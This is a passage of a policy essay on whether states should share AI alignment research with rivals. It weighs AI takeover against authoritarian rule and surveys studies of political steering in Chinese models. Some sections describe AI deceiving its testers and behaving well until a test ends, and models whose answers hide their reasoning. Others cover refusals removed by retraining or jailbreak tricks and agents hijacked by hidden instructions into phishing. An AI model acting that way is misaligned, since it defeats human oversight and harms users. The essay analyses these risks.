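| 50% | −1.4 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

If the chance of recovery is 20%, raising A to 0.3 is enough to reverse the burden of proof, so the dictatorship is preferable only if lasting rule would be clearly good, not merely better than nothing. Raising A to 0.3 matters much less if the chance of recovery is 50%.

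Survivors would probably have less hope of recovery under an AI than under a human dictator, because an AI would not age or depend on human supporters. So if people survived a takeover, the value of that outcome would depend mostly on how the AI chose to treat them.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, explored in a 2018 post whether an AI civilisation could be valuable even if it replaced us. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* analyses the post at length. In Christiano's deliberately implausible example, we simulate the Earth until evolution produces an intelligent species with a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and hand it over to them. Nobody would have aligned these beings with human wishes, but they might still love their children, argue about justice and make good use of the universe. Some people would accept them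 as successors if the alternative was a serious risk of extinction.

Christiano thought that the question of which AIs would be good successors might be the most important one in moral philosophy at the time. He did not conclude that every AI would be a good successor. He cared more about what such an AI wanted than about whether it had pleasant experiences, because its wishes would determine what happened to everything else.

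*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a forum post from April 2024, argues that people dismiss unaligned AI because they picture a machine that turns the universe into paperclips, and that nobody has shown that real systems would have such alien or random preferences. A critic who replied to the post expected people who reflected deeply on their values to become more altruistic, which would make human control more valuable. The critic conceded, however, that this and their other considerations did not amount to a clear and strong case.

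The challenge is a good reason not to treat A as exactly 0. But we can't use it to estimate how far above 0 A should be, because nobody knows whether an AI that took over would be conscious or would create conscious beings. A could even be negative, since an indifferent AI might build vast numbers of worker programs that could suffer, or spread through space and destroy other living things that would otherwise have flourished.

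A state considering whether to help its rival should be careful with this argument. The AI successors Christiano describes are valuable because of what they care about, and a state that withholds alignment research would be relying on luck for its rival's AI to care about the same things.

### Future people and extreme suffering

The scores also depend on whose lives count. Someone who cares only about people alive today will usually prefer the dictatorship, because extinction would kill all eight billion of them, but most could probably live under the rival's rule. On this view, an AI civilisation that arose after everyone's death would add nothing to A, however good it was.

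Someone who counts every future life equally, and thinks that creating happy lives is good, has far more at stake. If people and perhaps conscious machines settle other planets, nearly all lives will be in the future. A lasting dictatorship would then be enormously better than extinction if most of those lives were mildly happy and enormously worse if most were wretched, so the ranking depends almost entirely on whether L is above or below 0.

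A third view gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Suppose a lasting dictatorship gives 99% of people lives worth 1 each and keeps 1% in torment worth −50 each. If happiness and suffering count equally, the average is 0.49 and the dictatorship is much better than an empty world. If suffering counts three times as much, the average is −0.51 and the empty world is better. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the rival's rule and disagree about whether it is better than extinction.

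Even a small chance of large-scale torment can affect the result. Suppose lasting rule would normally score 0.1, but a vindictive regime would score −10. With a 20% chance of recovery, the dictatorship is worse than extinction if the chance that lasting rule would be vindictive is more than about 3.5%.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus, Clare Harris and their co-authors, suggests that the worst futures may come from AI that obeys fanatics rather than from AI that obeys nobody. They define fanatics as people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. They consider such fanaticism a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. A government of fanatics might want its enemies to suffer forever, and an obedient AI could make that possible.

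A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* distinguishes fanatics from "pure conquerors", who want power but do not want to inflict eternal suffering. Conquerors would also be more willing to compromise and to reconsider their goals. A state estimating L should therefore ask what a rival's leaders would do with people they had already defeated. The leaders' ambition and their treatment of opponents who still threaten them are poor guides to this.

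This is the best argument for the hawkish ranking, because it gives a reason lasting rule could be worse than an empty world. But it applies only if the rival's rulers are likely enough to be fanatics or sadists, and a government that uses it should consider how its own successors would look to the rival.

### A future under the Chinese Communist Party

In his post, Delaney tries to estimate what the party's rule would be like in the long run. He is not American and asked himself whether he supported the United States only because he has American friends. His approach is mostly utilitarian, and he acknowledges that people who value democracy, diversity or rights for their own sake will judge a future under the party more harshly.

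Delaney thinks the usual complaints about the party may matter less in the long run than they seem to. Governments repress people partly because they fear losing power, so a party that nobody could overthrow might tolerate more dissent. A superintelligence could also plan an economy well enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. He tentatively expects average welfare to be fairly high, but he admits that secure authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control.

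A drawback of his approach is that it leads him to conclude that the persecution of minorities this century would hardly affect the total. He expects nearly everyone in such a future to be culturally Han Chinese, partly because the party may have assimilated other peoples by force. A Uyghur or Tibetan reader could accept that arithmetic and still see it as a reason to reject the method.

Delaney prefers an American lead mainly because he thinks a future under the party would miss most of what is possible. He thinks liberal societies are better at moral progress, such as taking the interests of women, minorities and animals more seriously, and that power in China would remain with a few leaders. He cites Taiwan, which shares much of China's culture but has developed more liberal institutions, as evidence that the system of government is the problem. When a reader asked how well he knew China,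 he said he had no particular expertise and that his claim about Chinese moral philosophy was mostly an impression.

Preferring the United States, as Delaney does, is not the same as preferring an uncontrolled AI to one that China controls. If average welfare under the party would be fairly high, L is above 0, and even permanent rule by the party is better than extinction. People who use arguments like his to justify withholding alignment research also need to argue that L is well below 0.

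Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, was torn but thought he might slightly prefer a future dominated by the party, despite his family's history with it. He said the belief that some people deserve eternal divine punishment is more common in the West. He also feared that Western groups might break away with powerful AI and form space colonies under their own rules, where nobody could restrain the cruel ones. He considered both countries' futures incredibly risky if AI transformed the world soon.

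In February 2026 Althaus answered him with results from the survey in the fanaticism essay. The strictest measure counted people who agreed that we should create hell if it did not exist, chose "forever" as the length of the punishment, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Between 11 and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, compared with 19 to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. If these figures are right, religion does not predict such wishes well, since Pakistan is far more religious than China.

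The survey results may not be right. The researchers recruited 2,980 people online and kept 1,084 after removing those who failed attention checks, admitted to dishonest answers or contradicted themselves. Wei Dai noticed that in the unfiltered data, a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain. In the filtered data, a quarter seemed to think that at least 10% did. He took the large change as a sign that the Chinese respondents had been less careful, so careless answers might remain in the filtered data.

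Harris replied that people answering at random would rarely meet the strict definition, and that the share who met it changed little when the researchers used no attention checks. Her first point is fair, because "forever" was the last of 11 options, so a person who clicked at random and had an even chance of agreeing about hell would qualify less than 5% of the time. But people who tend to agree with everything, or to pick the last option, would qualify much more often. The sample also covered at least six countries, so each had an average of no more than about 180 people, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points.

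The survey is therefore weak evidence that Chinese people are more vindictive than Americans, and somewhat better evidence that a minority in both countries would accept extreme punishment. But it measures the wishes of ordinary people, while a government's AI might follow a handful of leaders.

### A future under the United States

The usual case for an American-dominated future is that the United States can correct its mistakes. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Erich Grunewald argued that American voters, courts, journalists and charities could restrain a reckless AI project or an attempt to seize power. He also thought the world would hear less about accidents in China, citing the suppression of information about COVID's origins. These are reasons to expect the r defined above to be higher under American rule.

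Several people doubted that these checks would survive. The commenter sanyer argued that whichever group controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in its country, including the voters and courts meant to restrain it. Mateusz Bagiński suggested that an AI could in principle combine everyone's wishes better than elections do. Sanyer thought the AI would much more likely serve its creators or whoever controlled it.

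American democracy may also weaken before anyone builds a superintelligence, as Kevin Xia pointed out under Delaney's post. Delaney agreed that the danger was very real and that AI could make it worse, but he still preferred a risk of autocracy to an existing autocracy. One commenter on the June 2026 post thought that a superintelligence obedient to the Chinese Communist Party might be no worse than one nationalised by the current US administration, though the commenter would have trusted the heads of American AI companies more than the party.

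A state's conduct abroad matters more to foreigners than its constitution. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a Chinese-Indonesian sociologist recalled that the United States supported the anti-communist purges of 1965–66 in Indonesia, in which between 500,000 and a million people died. American leaders encouraged the killing while presenting liberal democracy as a promise of freedom for everyone. Washington has more recently placed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, and *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* describes a hypothetical AI that automatically extends those sanctions to anyone who opposes American policy.

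One of the essay's authors agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility for the Indonesian killings, but blamed fanatical anti-communism rather than liberal principles. The author added that democracies can recognise such crimes because they have elections, independent courts and a free press. The US government eventually released documents about its role. The essay's historical data also partly support this defence. By its count, totalitarian governments were responsible for 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800, other authoritarian governments for 30% and democracies for less than 3%. But sorting deaths by type of government may understate democracies' responsibility for killings by foreign armies they supported.

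Other commenters pointed out that communists also blame their worst crimes on a failure to live up to their principles. The author thought the cases differ because liberal democracies have to evade their own safeguards to commit such crimes, while communist parties deliberately abolish the safeguards. That is a good reason to expect better treatment for American citizens, but a weaker one for Indonesians or Brazilians, who can't vote in American elections, and the documents came out decades after the victims had died.

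The outcomes of an American-led future may also vary more than those of a Chinese-led one. Elias Au-Yeung suggested in a comment on Delaney's post that this could make the worst outcomes more likely under the United States than under China. Suppose a good future scores 1. One power's rule has a 50% chance of giving way to a good future but scores −0.6 if it lasts, while the other's has a 20% chance and scores 0.1 if it lasts. The expected scores are 0.2 and 0.28, so the power more likely to give way to a good future is still the worse choice. Nobody knows whether these numbers fit either country, and a planner in Brasília has no obvious reason to match either set to China rather than the United States.

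## Whether an aligned AI would obey the government

The estimates of R so far assume that a rival who solved alignment would have an AI that obeys its government. But engineers at a company usually choose an AI's goals, and they might intend it to serve customers, the company, the ruling party, a single leader or a set of principles that rules out some orders. Even if a government controls today's models, the same methods may fail on a much more capable system.

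### How training sets the alignment target

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. At that point it can imitate a nurse, a propagandist or a swindler, and it serves nobody in particular. Developers give it a steadier character through further training. RLHF does this in three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and raters choose the one they prefer, following the developer's instructions.
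2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, r, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB)).
3. The developer adjusts the first model to write answers that score highly. A penalty for straying too far from its earlier writing keeps it from producing gibberish that happens to score well.

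Suppose someone asks for a leaflet calling people to a demonstration, and raters prefer a refusal in 90% of comparisons. The refusal then scores about 2.2 points higher than the leaflet, because ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. If raters preferred the leaflet 90% of the time, it would score about 2.2 points higher instead. The software and mathematics are the same in both cases, so whoever writes the raters' instructions decides which response the AI is trained to favour.

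Developers can also replace many of the ratings with written principles, a method that Anthropic calls constitutional AI. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains it on the rewritten version. A model then uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace the raters' in the second step. A principle could be "never help anyone seize power unlawfully" or "protect the leadership of the party". Written principles are easier to inspect than the habits of a thousand raters, but also easier for one person to change.

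Both methods reward answers that look right to a judge rather than putting the principle itself into the model, so either can produce the goal misgeneralisation described earlier.

The text a model is first trained on also has political effects, which perhaps nobody at the company chose. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared a public collection of training text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which made up 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and were about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Commercial models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases most typical of these articles, so the models had probably been trained on them. GPT-3.5 also gave more favourable answers about China's politics when the researchers asked in Chinese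 rather than English.

Beijing therefore seems to have some influence over American models that it does not regulate, though Waight and colleagues think it has been unintentional so far. They found a similar pattern across 37 countries, where models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language if the press was less free, but this is only a correlation. Describing a government slightly more favourably also falls far short of obeying it.

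### Whom the AI would obey

Suppose a president orders the army's AI to help cancel an election by force. The response depends on the alignment target.

| Alignment target | Likely response to the order |
|---|---|
| The user | Helps the president as it would help anyone else with access |
| The developer | Helps only if the company's rules allow it |
| The government as an institution | Refuses if the law does not give the president this power |
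| The president personally | Helps and keeps the plan secret |
| Fixed values that forbid seizing power | Refuses whoever gives the order |

The developers of today's commercial models set limits, and customers and users give instructions within them. A government that wants more than an ordinary customer gets has to persuade the developer, compel it by law, or build its own model.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Without such principles, it would help its operator stage a coup. That operator might be a company, a project leader or one part of the security services, so the rival's government may not be the one giving the orders.

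An AI that refuses some orders would lower R. If an AI that follows every order does 50 units of harm to the judging state and one that refuses to take part in aggression does 10, a 25% chance that the rival builds the second kind lowers R from 50 to 40. But a government that plans aggression has little reason to build an AI that would refuse to take part, so the chance is probably lowest for the rivals that other states fear most.

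Fixed values also have a drawback. An AI that judges for itself who is seizing power may mistake the plotters for the lawful side and refuse to defend an elected government. If its makers have protected those values against later changes, nobody can correct the mistake.

### Whether refusals survive retraining

A state that shares AI with a rival might train it to refuse to help with conquest or repression. Whether the refusal lasts depends on what the state shares. If the rival can only send requests to a model on the state's own computers, the state keeps control of the training and can cut off access. If the rival receives the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), it can try to remove the refusal with further training. If it receives only a method, such as a better way to make a model follow written principles, it writes its own principles and can leave the refusal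 out.

Waight and colleagues show that a small amount of additional training text can change a model's politics. They trained Llama 2, a small model from the American company Meta, on 6,400 state-scripted articles in Chinese. When prompted in Chinese, the retrained model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original almost 80% of the time. The original described China as an autocracy, while a version trained on scripted articles produced a denial that cited the "people's democracy".

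Hobbyists remove refusals from public models, and many people run these "uncensored" copies on their own computers. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that such copies no longer refuse but keep a bias about Taiwan, so removing a model's refusals does not remove everything it learned in training. This gives a state some reason to hope that its values will survive in a shared model, but relying on that would be rash, because a government trying to remove them would have far more money and patience than a hobbyist.

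A recipient may not even need to retrain the model. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. Even the American models complied with some requests, and a government could make thousands of attempts.

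Developers might one day make refusals that no recipient can remove. However, an owner cannot correct a model that resists every attempt to change it, and that is half of what makes an AI uncontrolled. To protect itself from the rival's orders, the state would have to rely on its own engineers having chosen the right values the first time.

### What Chinese models show about political steering

China offers the best evidence of a government setting limits on AI models that private companies build. Rules from 2023 require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or separatism. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia. Regulators also audit how models answer sensitive questions.

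Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, most of them 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

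The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general difference in quality or caution does not explain it. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested also came out before the rules took effect, which is consistent with the rules having caused later models to refuse. They warn that their study cannot prove this, since ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness.

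The steering can be clumsy, causing refusals that don't seem to serve the party. DeepSeek, for example, refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare the two. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed elsewhere. Only 12 requests produced an error or a blank reply. On another 72 topics, the reasoning contained the topic's keywords but the answer contained none of them. Neither happened with 20 topics unrelated to China. Counting keywords is a rough method, because an answer can discuss a subject in other words, but the contrast with the neutral topics suggests that something removed the subject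 between the reasoning and the answer.

The steering seems to go deeper on Taiwan. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all six Chinese models failed a ten-question test of how models treat Taiwan's sovereignty. DeepSeek-R1 passed none of the questions in either Chinese or English, and its reasoning repeated the official position that Taiwan has always belonged to China. An older DeepSeek model that answered without reasoning first had passed five in Chinese.

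Qiu and colleagues found a pattern in which training rewards a model for reasoning about one thing and telling the user another. Such training could produce a model that also withholds information from officials, though nobody has shown that this happens. An official who wants an obedient AI would need its answers to reflect its reasoning.

In NIST's tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of the party's misleading claims as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one of them, DeepSeek V3.1, did so in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that Moonshot AI's model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. That evaluation used a later, larger set of questions, and its results can't be compared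 with the earlier ones.

The US commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI", so NIST was hardly neutral. But the academic studies found similar results, and the difference between languages appears in most of them. That difference would make sense if the companies care most about what people in China read. It also means that a foreign ministry trying to spread the party's views abroad would not yet get much help from Kimi K2 Thinking.

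In the most careful experiment, reported in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful politics and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or invented country. They refused requests to organise people more often than requests to criticise, even when the organisers supported the government. Earlier research found the same priority among China's internet censors, who tolerate many complaints but suppress anything that might bring a crowd together.

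The same study's comparison of Chinese and American models provides much weaker evidence. The gap in refusals between the two groups was 18 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones, but randomly assigning the country labels would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The difference vanished when the researchers left out two of the four American models.

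Political steering may be harder to notice in newer models. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) queried nine models 21,708 times, either showing them politically sensitive images or asking about the people and events in them. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, open refusals became rarer and answers that advanced the government's account became more common. Users who get a refusal know that something is missing, but they may not realize it if they are told that the famous photograph of a man facing tanks in 1989 shows "a military parade". The four models also differed in size, and the newest had a different design, so politics may not be the only cause of the change.

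Taken together, the studies make it likely that a government can get private companies to shape what their models say, though this makes the models somewhat less accurate and useful. But the studies only test speech, so they don't show whether the models would obey the government. A chatbot that won't discuss Tiananmen Square will still write code for anyone who asks. None of the studies tested whether a model would follow an official's order against its developer's wishes, or whether it would refuse the same order from a foreign spy.

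The studies also provide little evidence about much stronger systems. A censor can easily see whether an answer about Taiwan follows the party line, but it is harder to judge whether a war plan or a million lines of software serves the government's interests, and RLHF teaches a model only what its raters can judge. American developers steer their models too. Waight and colleagues mention xAI's admission that a change to the instructions for its Grok chatbot had steered it towards a particular political topic. Beijing therefore has the same reason to ask who sets the goals of American models, and the same trouble inferring from today's chatbots whom a superintelligence would serve.

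### Whether any government could control a superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman argue that the AI a state should fear most from a rival is also the AI the rival's government is least likely to control. If AI improved gradually, other countries would keep up with the leader or stop its project. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires very rapid improvement, such as the intelligence explosion described earlier.

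Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they think such speed makes loss of control more likely. A control method that works on one system may fail on another that is many times more capable, and a race draws researchers away from finding a replacement. The argument doesn't depend on an estimate of the risk, because the assumption that makes the AI worth fearing also implies a higher risk.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker if the leading state is far ahead. A state with a five-year lead could improve its AI slowly, test each version and still end up with something nobody could resist. They think the state would lose such a lead or be attacked first. They may be right, but an attack requires rivals to notice the lead, agree on what it means and be willing to act. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the best Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind the leading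 American ones in April 2026. If either country gains enough time to be careful, it is more likely to be the United States. Beijing therefore has more reason than Washington to fear that its rival will build a decisive AI and keep it under control.

In *Control Inversion*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that people could not meaningfully control a superintelligence. By control he means being able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that control puts people in conflict with the system, and that they would lose to something faster and better at strategy. He adds that even perfect alignment would not solve the problem.

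The speed of an AI could by itself leave a government with the right to overrule it but little ability to do so. If a minister's AI made as many decisions in an hour as the ministry used to make in a year, she could read perhaps one in ten thousand, even if the AI were entirely willing to explain them all. By the time she objected to one, the AI would have made many others that depend on it.

The claim that control is inherently a conflict is less convincing. It holds for an AI that wants something its owners don't, but alignment researchers are trying to build one that accepts correction. Such an AI would have no reason to fight the minister, and it could slow down or bring her the decisions she would care about most. Nobody knows how to build such an AI reliably, so Aguirre has given good reasons to expect a low p for a superintelligence, but not a p of zero.

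If he were right that p is zero, both sides of the debate about sharing would have to change their minds. R would no longer matter, because no government would ever have an obedient superintelligence. Sharing alignment research could not raise p, and it might raise q by encouraging the rival to try. The most useful thing to share would be the evidence that control is impossible.

### Why R and p depend on each other

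Analysts often estimate R and p separately, asking how much harm a controlled AI would do and then how likely control is. Katzke and Futerman's argument shows why that can mislead. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely and that only fast progress makes an AI decisive. A government that deploys its AI keeps control 20% of the time if progress is fast and 90% of the time if it is slow. The chance of an AI that is both decisive and controlled is

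0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

Someone who estimated the two chances separately would find a 50% chance that the AI is decisive and a 55% average chance of control. Multiplying them gives 27.5%, almost three times the correct figure.

The same mistake distorts R and D. R should be the average harm over only those cases in which the government has control, and most of them involve slow progress and an AI that is not decisive. The harm figures from the earlier sections are 90 for a controlled AI that is decisive, 15 or 50 for one that is not, 100 for an uncontrolled AI that can overpower everyone and 12 for one that cannot. For the distant state, R is then

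(0.10 × 90 + 0.45 × 15) / 0.55 ≈ 28.6

The table compares the results with those from separate estimates.

| State | R, separate estimate | R, controlled cases only | D, separate estimate | D, uncontrolled cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant state | 52.5 | 28.6 | 56 | 90.2 |
| Exposed neighbour | 70 | 57.3 | 56 | 90.2 |

When the estimates are made separately, the neighbour has more to fear from its rival's controlled AI than from an uncontrolled one. Accounting for the dependence makes the uncontrolled AI the greater threat to both states, even though the underlying harms are unchanged.

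A long lead weakens the effect. If a third of the decisive cases came from a careful leader who kept control 90% of the time, the chance of a decisive, controlled AI would rise from 0.10 to about 0.22.

Hawks can reply, with good reason, that the 20% is not fixed. Better alignment research would raise it, and the state is considering sharing such research. If this help raised the chance of control under fast progress from 20% to 60%, the chance of an AI that is both decisive and controlled would triple to 0.30, more than the mistaken figure of 0.275. The outcome hawks fear would have been unlikely mainly because the rival had not yet received the help.

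Whether that makes the help a mistake depends on which of the two worst outcomes does more harm. If the rival would deploy the AI either way, the help changes the expected harm by 0.2 × (harm from the rival's world rule − 100). If world rule does 50 units of harm, the help lowers expected harm by 10 units. At 90 it lowers it by 2, and at 120 it raises it by 4.

When AI improves slowly, raising the rival's control over it from 90% to 95% adds about one unit of harm for the exposed neighbour, because the rival gains a more dependable army and most of the failures it avoids would have been small. Help that works only on slowly improving systems, such as a method for making today's models more reliable, could therefore strengthen the rival without reducing the risk of a takeover.

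It is unclear how much research done in advance could raise the 20%, since methods developed on weaker systems may not work on stronger ones. AI systems might also do the alignment research, as quickly as they did everything else. The government would then be relying on systems it could not fully check to tell it whether it could control their successors.

### A government that wrongly believes it is in control

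A government deploys an AI because it believes it can control the AI. This belief can be false, because good behaviour in training does not prove that an AI is obedient.

Tests help less as AI systems become more capable. Suppose a government tests its AI before deployment, and the test passes every system that is under control. Under slow progress, 90% of systems are under control and the test catches 70% of the rest, so about 97% of those that pass are under control. Under fast progress, only 20% are under control, and the test catches just 30% of the rest because a more capable system may recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Only about 26% of the systems that pass are then under control, and officials who learned to trust the test when progress was slow would be wrong about the others.

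Research that makes an AI look more controllable without making it so would be the worst kind to share. If R is 40, D is 100 and p remains at 0.5, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the expected harm from 35 to 56. D might also rise, because a rival that trusted its AI would connect it to more of its weapons and networks and monitor it less closely.

The AI may also obey someone other than the government. NIST's testers hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read while they worked. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models, and the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in a simulation. An army could believe its system was loyal while a foreign agency, or a criminal who had planted instructions on a web page, was controlling it. A state's spies might welcome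 such a weakness in a rival's AI, but other states and criminals could exploit it too.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control even if every AI did as it was told. Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI to draft the budget. The drafts are good, so officials check them less each year, and the ministry stops hiring people who could write a budget. After twenty years the minister still signs the budget, and the AI would still change any line if she asked. But she no longer knows which lines to ask about, and the only advice she can get comes from other AI systems. If the same thing happens in the army, the courts and the central bank, people will still be formally in charge of the state but will no longer direct it.

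Aguirre writes that advanced AI will "less and less bestow power" on people the way a tool does, and will instead absorb it. The newsletter Import AI concludes from Aguirre's essay that humanity might survive but unintentionally give away its power.

Competition makes it hard to stop handing decisions to AI. A general who insists on approving each manoeuvre may lose to one who lets the AI decide, and a company that waits for its managers may lose to one that doesn't. Generals and companies may regret the result and still be unable to hold back safely unless their rivals do too. A government that no longer needs its citizens as soldiers, officials or taxpayers also has less reason to listen to them, so ordinary people may lose influence long before ministers do.

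A gradual loss of control is less urgent than a sudden takeover. Rulers have always depended on advisers who knew more than they did, a slow change leaves time to reverse it, and an honest AI could warn the minister that she was losing control. But human advisers grow old, disagree with one another and have to live in the country they help to run. A warning is also of little use to a minister who can't act on it without falling behind a rival.

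In the formula, such an AI starts out controlled but may not stay that way. If real control has a 10% chance of lapsing each decade, it has about a 41% chance of lapsing within fifty years. A rival government that hoped to rule forever could also lose power this way. Whether outsiders should welcome that depends on the government and on what its AI systems continue to do. A cruel dictator slowly losing control of his state is different from an electorate slowly losing control of its own. Better alignment research would not prevent either loss, because no individual system has disobeyed.

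## How a rival acts with and without outside help on safety

The earlier examples used assumed values for q, the chance that the rival deploys its AI, but in practice the rival chooses whether to deploy. It will weigh what it could gain from an obedient AI against what it could lose from a disobedient one, so its choice depends partly on p, the chance of control.

Suppose a rival government gains 30 units from deploying an AI that it controls and loses 70 from deploying one that it doesn't. If the probability of control, p, is 0.5, deployment is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 70 = −20 to the government, so it holds back. If another state's help with safety raises p to 0.8, deployment is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = +10, and the government deploys. If the rival's AI does 40 units of harm to the helping state when controlled (R) and 100 when uncontrolled (D), the helping state has raised its own expected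 harm from 0 to 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52.

Now suppose the same government thinks it would lose 60 units by holding back, because other countries would pull ahead. It would rather lose 20 than 60, so it deploys even without help. In that case, help lowers the other state's expected harm from 70 to 52.

A state rarely knows which of these governments it is dealing with. In this example, help does more harm than good if there is more than about a 26% chance that the rival would hold back without help. This threshold is the break-even value of q in another form.

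More help is not always better, because the cautious government deploys once p passes 0.7. Help that raised p only to 0.65 would leave it waiting and still lower the expected harm from the government under pressure to 61. In practice, nobody could measure the threshold this precisely.

If the cautious government's officials wrongly think that p is 0.8 when it is really 0.5, they will deploy without help. Better alignment methods would then make their AI safer without making deployment more likely, and honest test results might persuade them to stop.

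### Seatbelts and brakes

Safer AI could make China a greater danger to the United States, according to RAND, much as a driver with seatbelts and good brakes may drive faster and more dangerously. If Chinese organisations trusted their AI more, they would use it for more critical civilian and military work, which would make China a stronger competitor. They might also give the army systems that were safer than before but still unreliable, and one of these could start a crisis. Or they could create the conditions for an accident large enough to spread beyond China's borders.

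Suppose a rival runs ten AI systems in critical jobs, each with a 10% chance of a serious failure, so it should expect one failure. If outside help provides better methods that cut the chance to 5%, and the rival responds by running 40 systems, it should expect two. The help reduces the expected number of failures only if the rival runs fewer than 20 systems.

Safety research can also make a rival's AI more capable. RLHF does this directly, because the ratings that teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests can also teach it to answer ordinary ones well. A rival could also use a test of an AI's hacking ability to train it to hack. RAND also mentions mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Researchers do this mainly to find out whether a system is safe, but a few of their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Those designs are no safer, and they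 are especially useful to developers short of computing power, such as Chinese companies facing American limits on chips.

RAND acknowledges that secrecy may only delay China, whose highly skilled AI researchers will probably discover most of the same methods sooner or later. But it argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster.

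The value of those months depends on what the rival does in the meantime. Suppose Chinese researchers need twelve months to discover a method that American researchers already have. If Beijing would wait for the method before deploying its AI, withholding it delays deployment by a year. If Beijing would deploy after three months anyway, withholding the method leaves it using a less controllable AI for nine months. Fast progress makes a short lead more valuable, but it also makes AI harder to control, as Katzke and Futerman argued, so it is more dangerous for the rival to lack a safety method.

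It would be difficult to keep the research secret anyway. Researchers published the basic method of RLHF in 2017, and a lot of later work is public too. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. To keep new methods from Beijing, Washington would have to stop American universities and companies from publishing them, which would also slow American progress on alignment.

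### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither a thief nor an officer who decides to start a war on his own can arm a locked weapon without the code. A state has good reason to want such locks on its enemy's weapons, since an unauthorised launch would kill as many of its people as an authorised one.

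In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues draw on a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), to explain why this was possible. Both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough for American experts to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons.

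The United States did not share the locks with China or Pakistan. Ding argues that this was because the technology had become more complex. Early locks were simple enough that a general description conveyed the idea. Later ones were much more closely tied to the weapon's electronics, so explaining them risked revealing how the weapon worked. A written description would also have been less useful, because complex technology depends on practical knowledge that specialists pass on by working together. Working together is easier when they already know one another and have agreed on what they must not discuss.

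RAND likewise stresses earlier contact between experts. American and Soviet specialists had already dealt with each other, but a lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other conditions tended to favour sharing.

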